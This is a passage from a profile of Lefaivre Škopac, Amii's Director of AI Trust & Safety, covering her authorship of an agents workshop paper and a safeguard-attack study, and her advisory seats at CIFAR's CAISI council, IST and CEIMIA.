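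Mila's *Tabitha Edith Lee*, a page about one of the authors, lists the paper at a workshop on agents held during the conference. The organisers, Agents in the Wild (2026), accepted research and position papers of up to nine pages, including unfinished work, and let authors submit them elsewhere afterwards. Reviewers didn't see the authors' names. Acceptance therefore means reviewers found the argument worth discussing, which is a lower standard than the main conference's.

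Lefaivre Škopac is listed eighth of nine authors on the agents paper. In machine learning, the people who did most of the work usually come first and senior colleagues come near the end. Her place fits her job as head of the programme, and crediting her with the formal argument would be a mistake. She is also the last of four authors on a July 2026 study of attacks on language models' safeguards. Her three co-authors, Mohammedalamen, Kevin Roice and Reginald McLean, also worked on the agents paper and are probably most of her team.

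### Her advisory posts

The advisory post closest to her job is a seat on the Research Council of CIFAR's CAISI programme. Brooks (2025) announced the members in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* on 3 February 2025, within weeks of Lefaivre Škopac's arrival at Amii. The council advises CIFAR on how to deliver the programme, while the programme's co-directors, Papernot and Régis, provide the scientific leadership.

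There are nine members besides the co-directors. Each of the three national institutes has two, a professor with a CIFAR research chair and a member of the institute's management. Amii's professor is Geoffrey Rockwell, who works on the ethics of technology, and Lefaivre Škopac is the member from its management. Her counterpart from Vector is Deval Pandya, who joined her working group on AI and ESG in 2023. This pattern suggests that her seat comes with her position at Amii, which describes her as its representative.

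So she advises a programme that gives grants to her own institute's Fellows. The same is true of the members from Mila and Vector, and Canada has few AI safety experts without a connection to one of the three. The announcement describes the council's role as advisory and doesn't task it with choosing projects, which limits the conflict of interest. CIFAR could limit it further by publishing how members step aside when their own institute's interests come up.

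Her second post is Senior Policy Advisor for Responsible AI at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US policy organisation that works on the security risks of new technologies. According to her IST biography, she advises on the governance and security questions that advances in AI raise. IST called its new advisers of 2025 "adjunct", which suggests a part-time role alongside her work in Edmonton. The biography lists no reports or projects she has worked on for IST.

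According to the same biography, she is on the advisory board of CEIMIA, the International Centre of Expertise in Montreal on Artificial Intelligence. CEIMIA is a non-profit with 18 member organisations. It starts and manages practical projects in responsible AI, often with partners in several countries. Its *Rapport d'activités* for the year to March 2025 gives the example of Weave, an open collection of electricity data from more than two million British homes. Researchers can use Weave to study local demand for power, which could help grids rely less on fossil fuels. CEIMIA also supports experts who work with the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024.

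Lefaivre Škopac is not among the eight directors that CEIMIA listed at the end of March 2025. This doesn't contradict the biography, because a board of directors runs an organisation, while an advisory board only advises it. She may also have joined later, since the biography gives no date. The evidence for this seat is weaker than for the other two because it doesn't come from CEIMIA itself. But advisers usually supply the information for their biographies, so the claim is probably accurate.

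Leadership Canada lists her as a participant and says she serves on community boards, but doesn't name them. In her profile, it also describes her team's research as "for the Canadian AI Safety Institute" (CAISI). She works for Amii, which describes itself as one of CAISI's partners, so the phrase is best read as describing what the research is for.

The latest dated evidence of her position is from July 2026, when Amii marked her as one of its own people in a list of conference papers. Amii's undated staff page still lists her as Director of AI Trust & Safety.
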